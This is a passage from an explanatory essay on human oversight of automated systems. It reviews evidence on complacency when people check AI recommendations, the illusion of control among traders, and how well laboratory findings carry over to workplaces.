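| Accuracy score, weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. The study has strong evidence that recruiters spent less time on each application with the better AI, about 11 seconds less with an 85% accurate AI than with a 75% accurate one. Its evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker, since the two groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions (p ≈ 0.5) and the difference in confidence-weighted score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to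 0.06).

The recruiters with the weaker AI took longer but opened hardly more of each application. They may have thought harder about the same information.

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. They spent little time on each application, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. An employer who saw only how little time they spent might conclude that they trusted the AI too much and encourage more overrides, which could make the decisions worse.

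Recruiters reportedly followed about 53% of the recommendations from an AI that was right 75% of the time. To also be right 75% of the time themselves, they would have had to reject about 95% of its wrong recommendations and about 31% of its right ones. That is hard to believe of people who got more than a quarter of decisions wrong without help, so "following" may mean something stricter than reaching the same decision as the AI.

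#### Experience and expertise

According to Dell'Acqua, the advantage of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. It raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, but the difference between the groups is smaller than its standard error, so testing this claim requires a larger sample. Both groups spent about ten seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI.

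Professional skill does not always protect people from bad advice. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied business consultants who used AI in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. One task combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. Ethan Mollick, a member of the team, wrote in Big Think that consultants got it right 84% of the time without AI but only 60–70% with AI.

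Years of experience and specialisation may also have different effects. HealthDay's *Diagnostic mammogram readings vary by radiologist* reports a study in which radiologists who had been in practice longer gave fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. Those who spent at least a fifth of their time on breast imaging were more accurate than the rest. Years of seeing few cancers might explain the first result, but so might differences in how older radiologists were trained.

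To learn how expertise affects supervision, researchers would have to test students and professionals with the same system, errors and incentives. The experiments with recruiters and consultants had no student group. However, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, which suggests that effects found in students can run in the same direction in professionals, though their size may differ.

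Dell'Acqua's experiment could also provide direct evidence about perceived control. Afterwards, the recruiters rated whether they had felt personally responsible for the decisions and whether they had known when to follow the AI. Dell'Acqua does not relate these ratings to time or clicks, but anyone with the data could.

### Pressures that experiments leave out

The recruiters worked alone and on one task at a time. Because competing tasks tend to reduce checking, single-task experiments probably overstate how much people check on a busy day at work. The trials with army aviators, who did four jobs at once, were more realistic in this respect.

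Accountability should have the opposite effect, but an experimenter may be able to add little of it among professionals who already answer for their work, such as the airline pilots.

Having a colleague check the same work can help or harm. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms that two radiographers and then two radiologists read. The radiologists did not at first see the radiographers' recommendations, which kept the readings independent. If two clerks independently catch half of the errors each, a quarter get through. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, then 49% get through, almost as many as the 50% that one careful clerk would miss.

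Stopping a system is rarely as simple at work as in a laboratory. A participant who wrongly rejects a recommendation loses a small part of a bonus, while a railway signaller who switches off automatic route-setting has to set every route by hand. Supervisors may check a system less if stopping it is difficult, because a suspicion is less useful when it is hard to act on. Researchers could test this by making participants do extra work each time they interrupt the system.

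### Traders with illusions of control

The nearest thing to a test of whether laboratory findings on perceived control carry over to workplaces comes from finance. In *Trading on illusions* (2003), Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues gave 107 trading staff a computer task designed to measure illusions of control. According to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment blog, the participants were 52 traders, 40 managers of traders and 15 senior managers at four investment banks in London. Those who showed stronger illusions on the task received lower ratings from their managers and earned less.

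This study has an advantage over studies that use locus-of-control scales, because its task was meant to identify people whose sense of control is mistaken. The researchers then compared the results with participants' performance in a real job, over which the researchers had no influence. If laboratory measures of illusory control captured only how people play artificial games, there would be no reason to expect them to be related to job performance.

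Trading also has some of the conditions under which people overestimate their control. BusinessLIVE's *The illusion of control relates both to delusions and insights* (2017) reports Fenton-O'Creevy's view that markets are noisy, stressful and competitive. Noise makes it hard for a trader to tell skill from luck. But the clerk doesn't compete with anyone, and a reliable benefits system is not noisy.

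The study is still far from a test of supervision, because the traders made decisions themselves and the researchers measured their performance, not their checking. An illusion of control could cost traders money by leading them to bet too much, even if they checked every figure carefully. For example, *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking* (Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya, 2016) found evidence that amateur currency traders credit random success to their own skill and then take more risk.

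It is also unclear whether illusions of control harmed the traders' performance or whether traders who were doing badly under pressure clung to a belief in their own influence. The relationship may also have been weak, since a simple correlation of about 0.19 is statistically significant in a sample of 107 people.

### Direction and size

In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell examined how well laboratory findings in general carry over to the field, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier research. Laboratory and field effects had a correlation of about 0.71 across topics, close to the figure from a smaller 1999 analysis. However, 14% of the effects changed direction in the field.

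Laboratory results matched field results more closely in occupational psychology than in social psychology. Fradera (2012) reports in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?* that the correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.89 in occupational psychology and 0.53 in social psychology. Only 2 of 71 occupational effects changed direction, compared with 21 of 80 in social psychology.

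These correlations would be a perfect 1 even if every effect were exactly half as large at work as in the laboratory, so they do not show that effects keep their size. Gregory Mitchell found almost no difference in size on average, but the differences for individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, measured in units of correlation. If that spread applies to research on automation, a laboratory correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance could plausibly become anything from about −0.2 to 0.5 at work. Small effects changed direction most often, in about 23% of cases, compared with 3% for large effects.

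The analysis does not cover human factors, so one has to judge which of the included fields it resembles. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Gregory Mitchell suggested that occupational psychologists try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to evoke the same thoughts or feelings with different materials. Monitoring experiments with engine gauges and life-support systems are closer to the occupational approach, while illusion-of-control experiments with lottery tickets and coloured lights are closer to the social one. By this reasoning, the monitoring results should carry over better to workplaces.

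The effect of rare targets is the laboratory finding most likely to hold in the same direction in workplaces, because volunteers screening luggage and radiologists screening patients both missed more targets when targets were rare. The size of the effect is uncertain for events as rare as the clerk's errors. Laboratory studies have not yet established that feeling in control affects how people review a system's work, so researchers cannot yet ask whether such an effect carries over.

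### Selecting or warning staff

A questionnaire used on individual employees has to measure the same thing in staff as it did in students and predict what each person will do, which takes more than showing that an average effect holds. The 1993 complacency scale shows how a questionnaire can fail to meet the first requirement, since people's answers to most of its parts were far less consistent in a later sample of online workers. Job applicants also have a reason to give the answers an employer wants, and hardly anyone applying to supervise a system would agree that watching it is a waste of time.

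Even if employees answered honestly and their scores stayed stable, a questionnaire would identify few careless supervisors. For example, imagined scores might have a correlation of 0.2 with poor checking in a group of 100 employees, 20 of whom check poorly. If the employer singled out the 20 employees with the worst scores, about six of them would be poor checkers, compared with four in a random draw, on the usual assumption that both measures follow a bell curve. The employer would wrongly suspect the other 14 and miss 14 poor checkers.

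Warning people does less harm than refusing to hire them, but the warning still has to reach the right people. An office could measure the ability that matters on the job by giving every clerk a few known errors to find and then showing them the results. The errors would have to be realistic, and the testing would take time. A clerk who catches two out of four could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so a few planted errors can teach a clerk something but are not enough to rank staff fairly.
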